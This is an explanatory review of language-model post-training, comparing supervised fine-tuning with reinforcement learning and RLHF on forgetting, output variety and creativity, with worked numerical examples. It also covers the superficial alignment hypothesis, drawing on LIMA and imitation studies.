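The explanation in *RL's Razor* is that reinforcement learning changes the model less. Suppose a question has two correct answers, and the model gives A 40% of the time, B 10% of the time and a wrong answer otherwise. If it samples its own answers and trains only on the correct ones until it is never wrong, it will give A 80% of the time and B 20%. If every demonstration says B, SFT will train it to give B every time. Both models are now always right, but the one trained on its own answers is closer to the original. Its KL divergence from the original is $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, because it gives each correct answer twice as often as before. The divergence for the SFT model is $\log 10 \approx 2.30$, because it gives B ten times as often. No model that is always right can have a divergence below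 0.69. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions and with a reward of 0 or 1, reinforcement learning converges to the closest such model available.

To test whether distance predicts forgetting, they trained a small network to tell even digits from odd ones and measured how much of its ability to classify clothes it lost. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an even digit, so SFT could use many different sets of correct labels. The KL divergence between the trained and original networks on the digit task, averaged over the trained network's answers, accounted for 93% of the variation in forgetting across both methods. When averaged over the original network's answers instead, it accounted for 96%, and for 71% in the language models.

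When Shenfeld and colleagues chose the correct labels that would change the network least, the network forgot less with SFT than with reinforcement learning. SFT on the outputs of a network trained with reinforcement learning also did as well as reinforcement learning. Forgetting therefore depends on which answers the model learns to give, and SFT can do well if its demonstrations are close to what the model would already say.

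The KL penalty isn't the main reason reinforcement learning forgets less than SFT, since Shenfeld and colleagues didn't use one, and Chen and colleagues found that removing it usually made little difference. Negative feedback doesn't explain the result either, because a version of reinforcement learning that ignored wrong answers forgot about as little as GRPO did. SimPO, which learns from fixed pairs of good and bad answers, forgot about as much as SFT. DPO also trains on fixed pairs, so it may forget about as much too.

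Developers can get much of the benefit with less compute. Chen and colleagues found that SFT caused substantially less forgetting when the model wrote new training answers at the start of each epoch. Answers written once, before training began, weren't enough. Developers can also mix in old data. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) shows, in a simplified theoretical model, that a model fine-tuned without old examples eventually loses the old behaviour completely, while making them 10% of the data preserves a 10% share of it.

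Distance on the new task doesn't always predict how much a model forgets. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) reports that greater distance went with more forgetting on one dataset but often with less on another, though each comparison included only six models. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that keeping a model's behaviour similar on new inputs protects its old skills only if the old inputs are similar to the new ones. For example, a model could stay very close to its original answers on maths problems while its poems change a great deal.

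### What changes inside the model

Shenfeld and colleagues couldn't explain why a larger shift on one task damages others. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, looked for an answer in models' internal activity. They trained two base models on the same maths data, with SFT or with reinforcement learning. To see which features each model used, they used a sparse crosscoder, a network that describes the activity of several models using one shared set of features.

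SFT added many features that the base model lacked and dropped some that it had. Most of the new features appeared early in training and stayed. Reinforcement learning added far fewer, and the most distinctive ones kept changing until late in training. On SciQ, a set of science questions, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 78.5% before either kind of training, 51.8% after SFT and 89.5% after reinforcement learning.

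Shi and colleagues then took questions outside maths that the base model got wrong and the reinforcement learning model got right. They looked for features that were more active in the reinforcement learning model on every test, and found 50 in one pair of models and 16 in the other. Switching these features off made the reinforcement learning models fail 14% to 46% of the questions, depending on the test. Turning them up in the base models corrected 13% to 56% of their answers. This suggests that the base models already had much of the knowledge they needed and that reinforcement learning made them more likely to use it.

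These percentages probably overstate the features' importance. On questions chosen this way, the reinforcement learning model's score can only fall and the base model's can only rise, so almost any disturbance would move the scores in the expected direction. Turning the features up or down had the same effects on two tests that hadn't been used to find them, which is better evidence. But the method selected features by comparing the reinforcement learning model with the base model, so it can't rule out that SFT strengthened them too.

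### How much of the slogan survives

SFT doesn't inherently memorise. With varied instructions, written-out reasoning and enough training, it produced models that followed new rules and improved in subjects they hadn't trained on. The claim that it does memorise is still a fair warning against the common practice of training briefly on narrow demonstrations that all have the same instructions. Reinforcement learning is less affected by bad demonstrations because the model writes its own answers, but it only works if the model can sometimes succeed.

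Fixed prompts are probably a smaller problem for chat assistants, since general chat datasets contain many thousands of different requests. They are a greater risk for a company that fine-tunes a model for one job.

The evidence that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting is stronger, but it may not extend to RLHF. InstructGPT lost more reading comprehension and translation ability in RLHF than in SFT, even with a KL penalty, until OpenAI mixed in pretraining text. The type of reward could explain the difference. When a checker gives only 0 or 1, the reward stops changing the model once all its answers are correct. With a reward model, a slightly different answer can nearly always score higher, so training keeps moving the model away from where it started.

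## Creativity: what each stage does to it

Kirk et al. and Karouzos et al. measured a loss of variety in summaries. This loss matters more in creative writing, because someone who asks for a poem or a joke may want one that nobody else has been given.

### Novelty and quality together

An answer is creative if it is both new and good. Variety is a property of a set of answers, such as the poems a model writes when a hundred people each ask for one. Randomness is a property of how the software picks tokens. A model can have plenty of either without being creative.

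| What the model writes each time | Quality | Variety | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random characters | None | Very high | High |
| The same fine, original poem | High | None | Only the first time |
| A different famous poem, recited from its training text | High | High | None |
| A different fine, original poem | High | High | High |

A model that gives every user the same good poem is the hardest case to judge. The poem is as good for the hundredth reader as for the first, but the repetition is a problem for a magazine that receives a hundred copies. A model that recites different famous poems would do well on any test that measures only quality and variety. Most studies of SFT and RLHF don't compare answers with existing text, so they show whether a model's answers are good and varied, but not whether they are original.

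Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, designed a measure that gives random strings no credit. In its simplest form, it divides the number of distinct good answers by the number of answers sampled. A model that writes 32 programs, of which 20 work and 12 of those do different things, scores 12/32. For stories, where no two are exactly the same, they score each pair as

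$$V(y_1)\,V(y_2)\,\big(1 - \text{Sim}(y_1, y_2)\big)$$

where $V$ is a story's quality and $\text{Sim}$ is the similarity of the two, all between 0 and 1.

The measure also separates variety from randomness. Raising the temperature makes a model's output more random. The temperature is a number that divides every logit before the conversion to probabilities, so a higher temperature makes the probabilities more even. When Shypula and colleagues varied the temperature on a programming task, the base version of Llama 3.1 had the greatest raw variety, but very few of its programs worked. The number of distinct working programs fell at very low temperatures because the model repeated itself, and at very high ones because the programs failed.

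### How much variety SFT removes

Estimates of how much variety training removes differ widely. In *Verbalized Sampling* (2025), Zhang, Yu and colleagues had the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 continue poems after each training stage. The base model's continuations of the same poem scored 45.4% for semantic diversity, the SFT model's 20.8% and the DPO model's 10.8%. SFT lowered the score by more percentage points than DPO, though each stage roughly halved it.

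Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, argue that SFT often reduces variety significantly, but they measured only a small drop. They sampled 32 answers to each of 100 general chat questions. After SFT, Llama-3.1-8B's score for variety of meaning fell from 14.2 to 13.9 out of 100, and its score for variety of wording fell from 73.6 to 71.1. The base model had five worked examples in its prompt, which probably made its answers less varied and the measured drop smaller. The type of request also matters, because good answers to a factual question have mostly the same content and leave much less room for variety than a poem does.

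Some of the variety that SFT removes isn't useful. In Shypula and colleagues' tests on 100 creative-writing prompts, SFT made a base model's stories much more alike, but it improved their quality enough that the combined score for quality and variety rose. By that measure, SFT increased creativity.

The result also depends on whether a researcher looks at tokens or at whole answers. Suppose two models write 200-token stories. The first chooses evenly among ten first words, each of which fully determines a different story. Its entropy is 2.30 nats per story, or 0.01 per token. The second always tells the same story but chooses evenly between two synonyms in 50 places. Its entropy is 34.7 nats per story, or 0.17 per token. The second model is 15 times as varied at the level of tokens, although it tells only one story.

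*Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* makes this distinction in a series of models trained under controlled conditions, and reports that SFT and reward-based training affect the two kinds of variety differently. A researcher who measures only token probabilities could therefore blame the wrong stage. Even with one measure, the answer may differ between models. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) note in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* that some model families lose the most variety in SFT and others in DPO.

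### A famous case blamed on RLHF

The 2022 post *Mysteries of mode collapse* did much to spread the belief that RLHF in particular makes models repetitive. It describes how text-davinci-002, a model OpenAI offered before ChatGPT, answered "are bugs real?" in almost the same way every time, often giving its chosen token a probability above 99%. When the author changed a sentence in the middle of an answer, the model usually returned to the same ending. Asked for a random number between 0 and 100, it strongly favoured 97, whereas the base model chose fairly evenly and only slightly favoured 42.

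Raising the temperature didn't produce other sensible answers. At 1.4 the answers hardly changed, and at 1.9 they became nonsense. The favoured tokens were so much more probable than the rest that raising the temperature enough to sample other good tokens meant sampling bad ones too.

The post was originally titled "Mysteries of mode collapse due to RLHF", but its author later added a correction after learning from several sources that OpenAI hadn't used RLHF for text-davinci-002. According to Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?*, which cites OpenAI's list of models, OpenAI had fine-tuned text-davinci-002 on human-written demonstrations and highly rated model answers. OpenAI did use RLHF to train its successor, text-davinci-003.

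So a standard example of RLHF reducing variety actually came from supervised training, though RLHF can evidently cause the problem too. Even in this example, people's ratings decided which model answers the new model would copy. If those answers came from models that were already repetitive, SFT would have passed the repetition on, as it did with the template in Karouzos and colleagues' summaries. The post also describes a summarisation model that OpenAI had deliberately trained too hard against a reward model. Nearly all of its summaries followed one template, complete with misspellings such as "postponees".

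### The chat template as a cue

During SFT, developers usually wrap every example in a chat template, a fixed pattern of markers that shows where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) tested whether the template makes answers more alike. They gave five fine-tuned models the same requests both in the full template and as plain text, changing nothing else.

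Plain-text prompts gave more varied answers than the chat template in 41 of 45 comparisons. On one set of story openings, the variety of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's continuations doubled without the template, from 0.19 to 0.38. In another test, one model wrote 1,024 news items. Most were about science with the template, but without it they also covered sport, health and politics. Higher temperatures didn't remove the difference, and even the plain words "user" and "assistant" reduced variety.

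One of the five, Tulu-3-8B-SFT, had no preference stage. Its variety on the same story openings rose from 0.39 to 0.56 when the template was removed, so SFT alone can produce the effect. It was also the most varied model on all three story tasks, with or without the template. The five models differ in many other ways, so its greater variety is only weak evidence that a preference stage would have made it less varied.

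Yun and colleagues suggest that the template works as a cue. Its markers came before every demonstration in training, so when they appear, the model writes like the demonstrations. If so, SFT hasn't erased the other answers, since the same model can still produce them without the cue. But leaving out the template has drawbacks. Some of the extra variety may come from answers that don't address the request, which the variety scores don't penalise. Yun and colleagues also found that models did worse at school maths and at following explicit instructions when the format didn't match the one used in training.

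### Fine-tuning without the narrowing

SFT can also increase variety. Skobelev and colleagues measured how often two independent answers to one prompt coincide. If the possible answers have probabilities $p_i$, the chance is

$$C = \sum_i p_i^2$$

The probability that two sampled names match is 0.10 when ten café names are equally likely, and 0.83 for the narrowed café model, which gives one name a probability of 0.91. Dividing a model's figure by the figure for people gives a ratio above 1 when the model repeats itself more than people do.

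They took four small chat models and fine-tuned them on people's answers to three large social surveys. Before this training, three of the models had typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. With enough survey data, the ratios for all four came close to 1. On programming problems, some models started out less varied than human programmers and others more varied, and SFT moved both groups towards the human level.

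Limited data can still narrow a model. Suppose people split evenly between two answers, but a small sample leaves the model at 70/30 one way or the other. Averaged over many such samples, the model is unbiased. But each time, two responses from the model match 58% of the time instead of 50%, because squaring the probabilities gives extra weight to the larger one. A model that starts out more varied than the people it is learning from can instead remain too varied, so Skobelev and colleagues conclude that SFT has no built-in bias towards repetition.

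They prove that the gap in $C$ between a model and its demonstrators is at most the square root of the model's excess loss, the amount by which its average loss on whole answers exceeds the lowest possible. If a model is within 0.01 nats of the minimum, its $C$ can therefore differ from the demonstrators' by at most 0.1. This bound is useful for survey replies of a few tokens. In a 200-token answer, however, an excess of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 2 nats, so the bound is above 1 and guarantees nothing. Surveys also contain many people's answers to the same question, which chat datasets usually lack.

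When each prompt has only one demonstration, developers can change the loss instead. Where ordinary SFT pushes each of the other tokens down in proportion to its probability $p_v$, Li, Chen and colleagues' method, GEM, does so in proportion to

$$q_v = \frac{p_v^{1/\beta}}{\sum_u p_u^{1/\beta}}$$

where $\beta$ is a setting between 0 and 1, unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty. This takes more from tokens the model strongly favours and less from unlikely ones. The upward push on the demonstrated token is $1 - q_y$, which shrinks quickly once that token is in the lead. In the café example, GEM and SFT start with the same push of 0.9. By the time the demonstrated name has reached 91%, SFT is still pushing it up by 0.09, but GEM with $\beta = 0.7$ pushes by only 0.014. Training has almost stopped while the other names still have some probability.

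GEM's effect on quality is encouraging but harder to judge. Li, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on about 61,000 chat examples. Single answers were about as good with GEM as with SFT. When they drew 32 answers to each chat question and kept the best, GEM's win rate against GPT-4 was 50.4%, compared with 47.3% for SFT. But the same reward model picked the answers and calculated the win rate, so the gain may partly reflect that model's biases. The code result is more reliable because tests check whether each program works. With 100 attempts per problem, the share of problems solved at least once rose from 75.5% with SFT to 82.5% with GEM.

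With unlimited data, the method would give each answer a probability proportional to $p^\beta$, where $p$ is how often the demonstrators give it, making rare answers more common than in the demonstrations. If 1% of demonstrations contained a particular mistake and the rest agreed on the right answer, the mistake would appear in nearly 4% of the model's answers at $\beta = 0.7$. The extra variety is worth the added mistakes for story ideas, but not for drug doses.

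A simpler approach, adding a reward for high entropy to the SFT loss, worked badly. The reward is strongest for the least likely tokens, and most of those are nonsense. A model trained this way put fragments of code and foreign words into an answer about Atlantis.

### How a small preference becomes a large one

On reasoning problems, training with rewards doesn't seem to widen the range of answers a model gives after SFT has narrowed it, even though, like the preference stage, it can reward any good answer and not just the demonstrated one. *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning* reports that SFT raised the share of problems models solved in one attempt while the share they solved at least once in many attempts fell quickly, and that reinforcement learning didn't reverse the fall.

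The formula for the optimal model under a KL penalty shows why RLHF has the same difficulty. Suppose the SFT model chooses evenly between two equally good openings for a story, but the reward model scores one of them 0.2 higher. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a gap of 0.2 means that people prefer that opening only 55% of the time. RLHF multiplies the odds of choosing that opening by $e^{0.2/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the strength of the KL penalty.

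| $\beta$ | Higher-scoring opening | Other opening |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 45% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 40% |
| 0.1 | 88% | 12% |
| 0.02 | 99.995% | 0.005% |

When the penalty strength $\beta$ is 1, the model uses each opening as often as people prefer it, and a weaker penalty exaggerates their preference. InstructGPT used $\beta = 0.02$, but training usually stops well before it reaches the optimum.

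With equal rewards, the split would stay at 50/50 whatever the penalty. Preference training can therefore preserve variety, but only if the reward model gives equally good answers equal scores, and a neural network almost never gives two different texts exactly the same score. Random differences in score lead the assistant to favour an arbitrary answer to each prompt, while systematic ones lead it to favour the same kind of answer to every prompt, so that its stories on different subjects start to resemble one another.

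A different kind of penalty may not solve this. Skobelev and colleagues cite a 2026 analysis in which GX-Chen and others examined common combinations of rewards and penalties, including penalties that measure the divergence in the opposite direction. For many of these combinations, the optimal model also concentrated on a few answers.

### Raters' taste for familiar text

Zhang and colleagues argue that one such systematic difference comes from the people who rate answers. Psychologists have long found that people tend to like what is familiar and easy to read. If raters do too, the reward for an answer is its true quality plus a bonus for being typical, which Zhang and colleagues represent with the answer's log-probability under a base model:

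$$r(x, y) = r_{\text{true}}(x, y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)$$

Putting this into the formula for the optimal model, with the base model as the starting point, gives

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)^{1 + \alpha/\beta}\; e^{r_{\text{true}}(x, y)/\beta}$$

Among equally good answers, the last factor is the same, so it cancels out. Training then raises each answer's probability to a power greater than 1, which shifts probability from rare answers to common ones.

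To measure $\alpha$, they used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They compared 6,874 pairs of answers that had the same prompt and equal correctness ratings, and found that people rated the more typical answer as more helpful. They estimated $\alpha$ at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another.

Suppose two equally good café names, each a single token, have base probabilities of 60% and 40%. With $\alpha = 0.57$, the more typical name gets a bonus of 0.23, so raters would choose it about 56% of the time. At $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal model would output that name 94% of the time.

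For longer answers, the estimate can't be used directly in the formula, because Zhang and colleagues measured log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For answers of 100 tokens, the equivalent $\alpha$ would be 0.0057, and the power at $\beta = 0.1$ would be only about 1.06. The bias could still matter, because long answers differ enormously in probability. If each token of one answer is on average 1.4 times as likely as each token of another, the estimate implies a bonus of about 0.2 for the likelier answer, the same gap that turned an even split between story openings into 88/12.

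It is also debatable how much of this is bias. When two answers are equally correct, a rater can reasonably find the clearer one more helpful, and clear writing tends to be more predictable. The evidence shows that raters reward typical text, but not that this is a mistake in an explanation of a tax form, for example. In fiction, the same taste favours clichés, and a more accurate reward model wouldn't correct this because it would only predict the raters' taste more precisely.

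### More good answers, but more of them alike

Shypula and colleagues' results are the strongest evidence that preference training can still help creativity. They compared base, SFT and preference-trained versions of Llama and Tülu models on 108 open-ended programming tasks and 100 story prompts, with 32 programs for each programming task. The programming tasks described the input, such as lists of four numbers, but not what the program should do with it. The researchers counted a program as good if it ran without errors and returned something, and treated two programs as the same if they gave the same output on every test input. GPT-4.1-mini rated the stories for quality and similarity.

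The table compares preference-trained models with SFT models. Each figure is the difference between their average scores, measured in standard deviations. A difference of 0.8 is normally considered large.

| | Programs | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | +0.97 | +2.36 |
| Variety, ignoring quality | −1.86 | −2.39 |
| Quality and variety combined | +0.77 | +1.54 |

The preference-trained models' stories were more alike but so much better that the combined score rose. This can happen easily because the score multiplies the difference between two stories by the quality of each, so quality counts twice. Suppose an SFT model's stories have a quality of 0.5 and a similarity of 0.3, so that each pair scores 0.5 × 0.5 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.175. If preference training raises quality to 0.8 and similarity to 0.6, each pair scores 0.8 × 0.8 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.256. The score rises by 46%, even though the difference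 between stories falls by 43%.

For code, the gain came mainly from reinforcement learning, since DPO's advantage over SFT was small enough to be due to chance. Shypula and colleagues also found that, among working programs, the preference-trained models repeated themselves more than the SFT models did, so their lead came from writing more working programs.

Which model is more useful therefore depends on how easily the user can discard bad answers. Someone who reads every answer is better off with a model that rarely writes a bad one, but someone who can test thousands of programs automatically might prefer the SFT model, because its failures are easy to discard and its successes overlap less. Shypula and colleagues fixed the number of samples at 32 and note that the comparison could change with more samples if some kinds of model stop producing new ideas sooner.

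### Asking for the whole range

A preference-trained model can often produce more variety than it shows. Zhang and colleagues draw out this variety with verbalized sampling, which means prompting the model for several answers at once, each with its probability. A model asked to name a US state usually answers California or Texas. When Claude 4 Sonnet was asked for a distribution over states, its probabilities were close to the frequencies of the states' names in a large collection of training text. A model asked three separate times for a story beginning "Without a goodbye" wrote about the disappearance of a woman named Elara each time. With verbalized sampling, it wrote about an email from an old friend, the last star going out, and a disc jockey who collapses in the middle of a song.

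*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) measures the same contrast. Models asked to choose evenly between options gave the same one more than 94% of the time. In some cases the favoured option's logit was over 14 higher than the next option's, so even at a temperature of 2 that option would be about 1,100 times as likely.

To measure variety, Zhang and colleagues also had people compare pairs of poems, stories or jokes on the same topic and rate each pair from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

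| | One at a time | Five at once | Five at once, with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all the improvement came from asking for five at once, which stops the model from repeating the joke it has just told. Asking for probabilities helped more with poems and stories. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that it had little benefit on simple questions with many right answers. With up to 100 answers per question, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model found 94% of the right answers when asked for probabilities, up from 92% without them, while GPT-4o found 87%, down from 93%.

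Verbalized sampling recovers only part of the lost variety. The base model's poems had a variety score of 45.4%. After DPO, the Tülu 3 model's poems scored 10.8% without verbalized sampling and about 30% with it. Asking for several texts at once also lowered their quality somewhat, though less in larger models.

People rated only the variety of these texts, while an AI judge rated their quality, so the experiment doesn't show that readers found the more varied stories as good. Skobelev and colleagues describe a human-judged 2024 experiment by Doshi and Hauser that looked at both quality and variety. Stories that people wrote with AI help got higher ratings individually but resembled one another more. Shypula and colleagues mention a similar result for essays, which were less varied when people wrote them with an RLHF-trained model than with a base model.

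### Rewarding quality and variety together

Developers can also make variety part of the reward. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced DARLING, which samples several answers to a prompt and uses a classifier to group those that say essentially the same thing. DARLING then multiplies each answer's quality score by the share of the other answers that differ from it.

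Suppose a model writes four jokes about programming, all with a quality of 0.9, and two of them make the same pun on "bug". Each of those two differs from two of the other three jokes, so its reward is 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.6. The other two differ from all the rest, so each gets the full 0.9. The average is 0.75, so training makes the two puns less likely and the other two jokes more likely. Ordinary GRPO would not have changed how likely any of them is, because they are equally good. Since the reward multiplies quality by variety, a unique but nonsensical joke with a quality of 0.2 gets only 0.2. Adding a bonus for variety instead might have put it ahead of a good joke that was told twice.

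Li, Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 real user prompts with DARLING and three other methods. One was DivPO, a form of DPO that trains the model to prefer the most unusual of the high-quality answers to the least unusual answer. Another was GRPO with extra reward for answers to which the model assigned low probability. The creative-writing score is an Elo rating, which rises as a model wins more comparisons.

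| Training | Distinct answers per prompt | Chat win rate | Creative-writing rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original chat model | 5.28 | 31.9% | 636 |
| GRPO on quality only | 2.08 | 48.7% | 659 |
| GRPO with a bonus for unlikely answers | 3.53 | 45.6% | 724 |
| DivPO | 4.34 | 43.5% | 639 |
| DARLING | 5.49 | 55.2% | 905 |

Training for quality alone removed more than half of the variety and barely improved creative writing. DARLING, which also rewards variety, preserved it and did best on every measure. Li, Zhang and colleagues think this reward made the model try more kinds of answer during training, which helped it find better ones. They also found gains in competition maths, both when the model had one attempt at a problem and when it had many.

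In the 70-billion-parameter version, rewarding quality alone had a larger effect. GRPO, which does this, raised the creative-writing rating from 737 to 1,261, but the number of distinct answers fell from 2.95 to 2.31. DARLING, which also rewards variety, raised the rating by another 270 points and increased the number of distinct answers to 4.26. A preference stage can therefore make each piece of writing much better while making the collection less varied, and a reward for variety can restore the lost variety.

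AI judges gave all the quality scores, and they may like some kinds of unusual answer more than people do. One of the printed examples gives some reason to doubt the scores. A user asks for a single suggestion for where to buy a leather wallet, without the reasoning. The original 70-billion-parameter model answered "Amazon" all four times. After DARLING, the model suggested Fossil, Bellroy, Coach and Bellroy again. These answers are more varied and perhaps more helpful, but each came with several lines of the reasoning the user had asked it to leave out.

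Some requests need consistent answers, and a model that gave a different answer each time someone asked about a medicine would be dangerous. Two methods from 2026 therefore try to let users turn variety on. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) trains a model with special tokens that each stand for a different kind of answer, so changing the token changes the approach. *PRISM* also adds a control over which kind of answer the model samples. In maths and coding, models trained this way kept their variety during later reinforcement learning, while models that started from ordinary SFT lost it.

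## How the two stages divide the work in practice

Most developers use both stages. RLHF depends on SFT to produce a model that responds in the format and manner of an assistant and sometimes answers well. That model also serves as the reference for the KL penalty. SFT can also do part of RLHF's work, because many demonstrations now come from models already trained on human preferences.

### What SFT hands on

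The chat template sets the format. Besides the user's and assistant's turns, it usually has a system message for the developer's instructions, according to the *Instruction Fine-Tuning* chapter of Lambert's RLHF Book. SFT teaches the model to start answering when the assistant's turn begins and to stop when the answer is complete. All later training uses the same template.

Reinforcement learning often fails without this preparation. *ACLArena* (2026) reports that when models went straight to reinforcement learning on search tasks, fewer of their answers had a valid format and more hit the length limit. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026), Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a 4-billion-parameter model, had to call software tools over several turns. Without SFT on the task, its reward soon fell to almost zero and stayed there, while after SFT it rose close to the maximum. The model had already been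 through general chat training, so even a finished assistant may need demonstrations before reinforcement learning in an unfamiliar format.

Developers collect comparisons by having contractors rank the model's outputs, so it helps if the model already responds like an assistant. If contractors had ranked GPT-3's raw continuations, they would have spent much of their time marking down outputs that continued a question as an exam paper or a list of further questions. After SFT, most answers are plausible, so contractors can compare them on finer points such as length, clarity and accuracy.

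*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) illustrates why reinforcement learning needs a starting model that sometimes succeeds. If the model solves 10% of maths problems, reinforcement learning might raise this to 80%, but if it solves none, every reward is zero and it learns nothing. The success rate also matters when it is above zero. Suppose training samples eight answers per problem and needs at least one correct answer to learn from. A model that succeeds 10% of the time gets at least one correct answer on 57% of problems, while a model that succeeds 0.1% of the time does so on only 0.8%. SFT that raises the success rate from 0.1% to 10% therefore makes about 70 times as many problems useful for training.

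RLHF depends less on the model producing fully successful answers, because a reward model can score one poor answer above another. But the reward model's scores are reliable only for answers like those it was trained on, which for InstructGPT came mostly from SFT models.

The KL penalty should use the SFT model as its reference, because that keeps the trained model close to one that already answers questions. If the base model were the reference, the penalty would favour whatever usually follows a question on the internet, including mark allocations such as "(2 points)".

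### LIMA and the style hypothesis

How much a developer needed beyond a small, careful SFT stage was an open question in 2023. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter base model LLaMA on 1,000 examples, with no preference stage. They took 750 of the examples from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for fiction, wrote 200 themselves, and adapted 50 from a collection of language tasks. The prompts varied, but the answers all had the style of a helpful assistant.

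Crowd workers compared LIMA's answers with those of other systems on 300 prompts, and could call a tie.

| Compared with | LIMA's answer was as good or better |
|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 (OpenAI, trained with RLHF) | 65% |
| Bard (Google) | 58% |
| Claude (Anthropic) | 46% |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 43% |

People also tended to prefer LIMA to a model fine-tuned from the same base on 52,000 machine-written examples. In tests with a smaller model, training on up to 16 times as much data from one source did not improve the model, but using more varied prompts and better answers did.

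Zhou and colleagues took this as strong support for what they call the superficial alignment hypothesis, the idea that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and later training teaches it which style and format to use with users. Their best evidence may be a follow-up experiment in which they added 30 conversations to the training data, hardly enough to teach a model to converse from scratch. LIMA had been trained only on single questions and answers, and it failed in 15 of 42 turns of live conversation. After they retrained it with the added conversations, it failed in one of 46.

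*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) took the idea further by not changing the model's parameters. Its method, URIAL, puts instructions and a few worked examples in the prompt and gets surprisingly good answers from base models.

LIMA also provides evidence on whether SFT overfits. Zhou and colleagues trained the model for 15 epochs. Its answers improved while perplexity on held-out text got worse, as with InstructGPT, so they chose the final checkpoint by reading answers to 50 held-out prompts. The model also seemed able to handle unfamiliar requests. It gave excellent answers to 45% of 20 prompts unlike any in its training data, compared with 50% of a general sample, though 20 prompts are too few for a firm conclusion.

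The experiment can't show that a preference stage is unnecessary. The rival systems had different base models, and nobody gave LIMA a preference stage to see what it would add. The table counts ties in LIMA's favour, so GPT-4's answer was strictly better in the remaining 57% of comparisons. Zhou and colleagues say that LIMA was less robust than commercial products, because an unlucky sample or an adversarial prompt could easily produce a weak answer.

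### Imitating ChatGPT

A second experiment gives a reason to distrust ratings like LIMA's. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace et al., 2023) fine-tuned base models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers, most of them from conversations that users had posted online. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. The researchers were impressed until they tested the models' knowledge.

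The table shows accuracy on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge on which ChatGPT scored 31%.

| Base model | Before fine-tuning | After copying ChatGPT's general conversations | After copying ChatGPT's answers to similar factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 17% | 10% | 22% |
| LLaMA 13B | 20% | 15% | 27% |

Training the models to imitate general conversations made them less accurate, and adding more conversations didn't help. The models did learn ChatGPT's style. On prompts that ChatGPT answered with a list, the base model also gave a list 13% of the time and the imitation model 81%. When ChatGPT answered the same prompts a second time, it gave a list 83% of the time. The share of answers with an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. When asked to compare two reinforcement learning algorithms, the imitation model produced a tidy list of differences that were all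 wrong. Crowd workers without the relevant expertise could easily miss such errors.

Gudibande and colleagues agree with LIMA that knowledge comes mainly from pretraining. They disagree about how good the resulting assistant is, because LIMA's main results came from the kind of comparison that a response can win on style without substance.

Imitation did work on a narrow task, where training on 6,000 questions like those in the test closed much of the gap to ChatGPT. Karouzos and colleagues also got their best news summaries by training a model to copy a stronger one on that task. Copying can also pass on more skill now than it did in 2023, at least in maths, where demonstrations often include pages of reasoning as well as the answer.

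### Testing the hypothesis

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, separated style from skill by counting different kinds of error. They fine-tuned Llama-3 models on growing numbers of school maths problems and questions that need several steps of reasoning. About 100 examples removed most mistakes of format, but errors of reasoning kept falling as they added more. Accuracy $P$ followed a power law in the number of examples $D$:

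$$P \propto D^{1/b}$$

Under this law, each doubling of the data multiplies accuracy by the same factor, $2^{1/b}$, so a thousand examples are no natural stopping point.

They also fine-tuned one Llama-3 8B model on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 maths problems. On the maths test, the LIMA version got 14.7% right and the maths version 46.5%. But when GPT-4o compared the same answers, it preferred the LIMA version's 84.4% of the time and the maths version's 0.24%. It evidently favoured chatty answers even when they were wrong and the terse ones were right. On the multi-step questions, its preferences did agree with accuracy, so win rates aren't always this misleading.

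*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) measured how much of an aligned model's improvement can be reproduced by changing only the base model's last layer, which turns its internal activity into token scores. It concludes that alignment is partly superficial, but that the rest involves reasoning and understanding of context. This result depends on the paper's definition of superficial, which covers only changes to the last layer.

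Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, propose a more general definition. They ask how short a computer program can be if it may use the model's parameters $\theta$ and has to reach a score of at least $\delta$ on a task $T$:

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

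The program could contain a prompt, some compressed training examples or a small set of extra parameters. If a very short program is enough, most of what the task requires must already be in the model.

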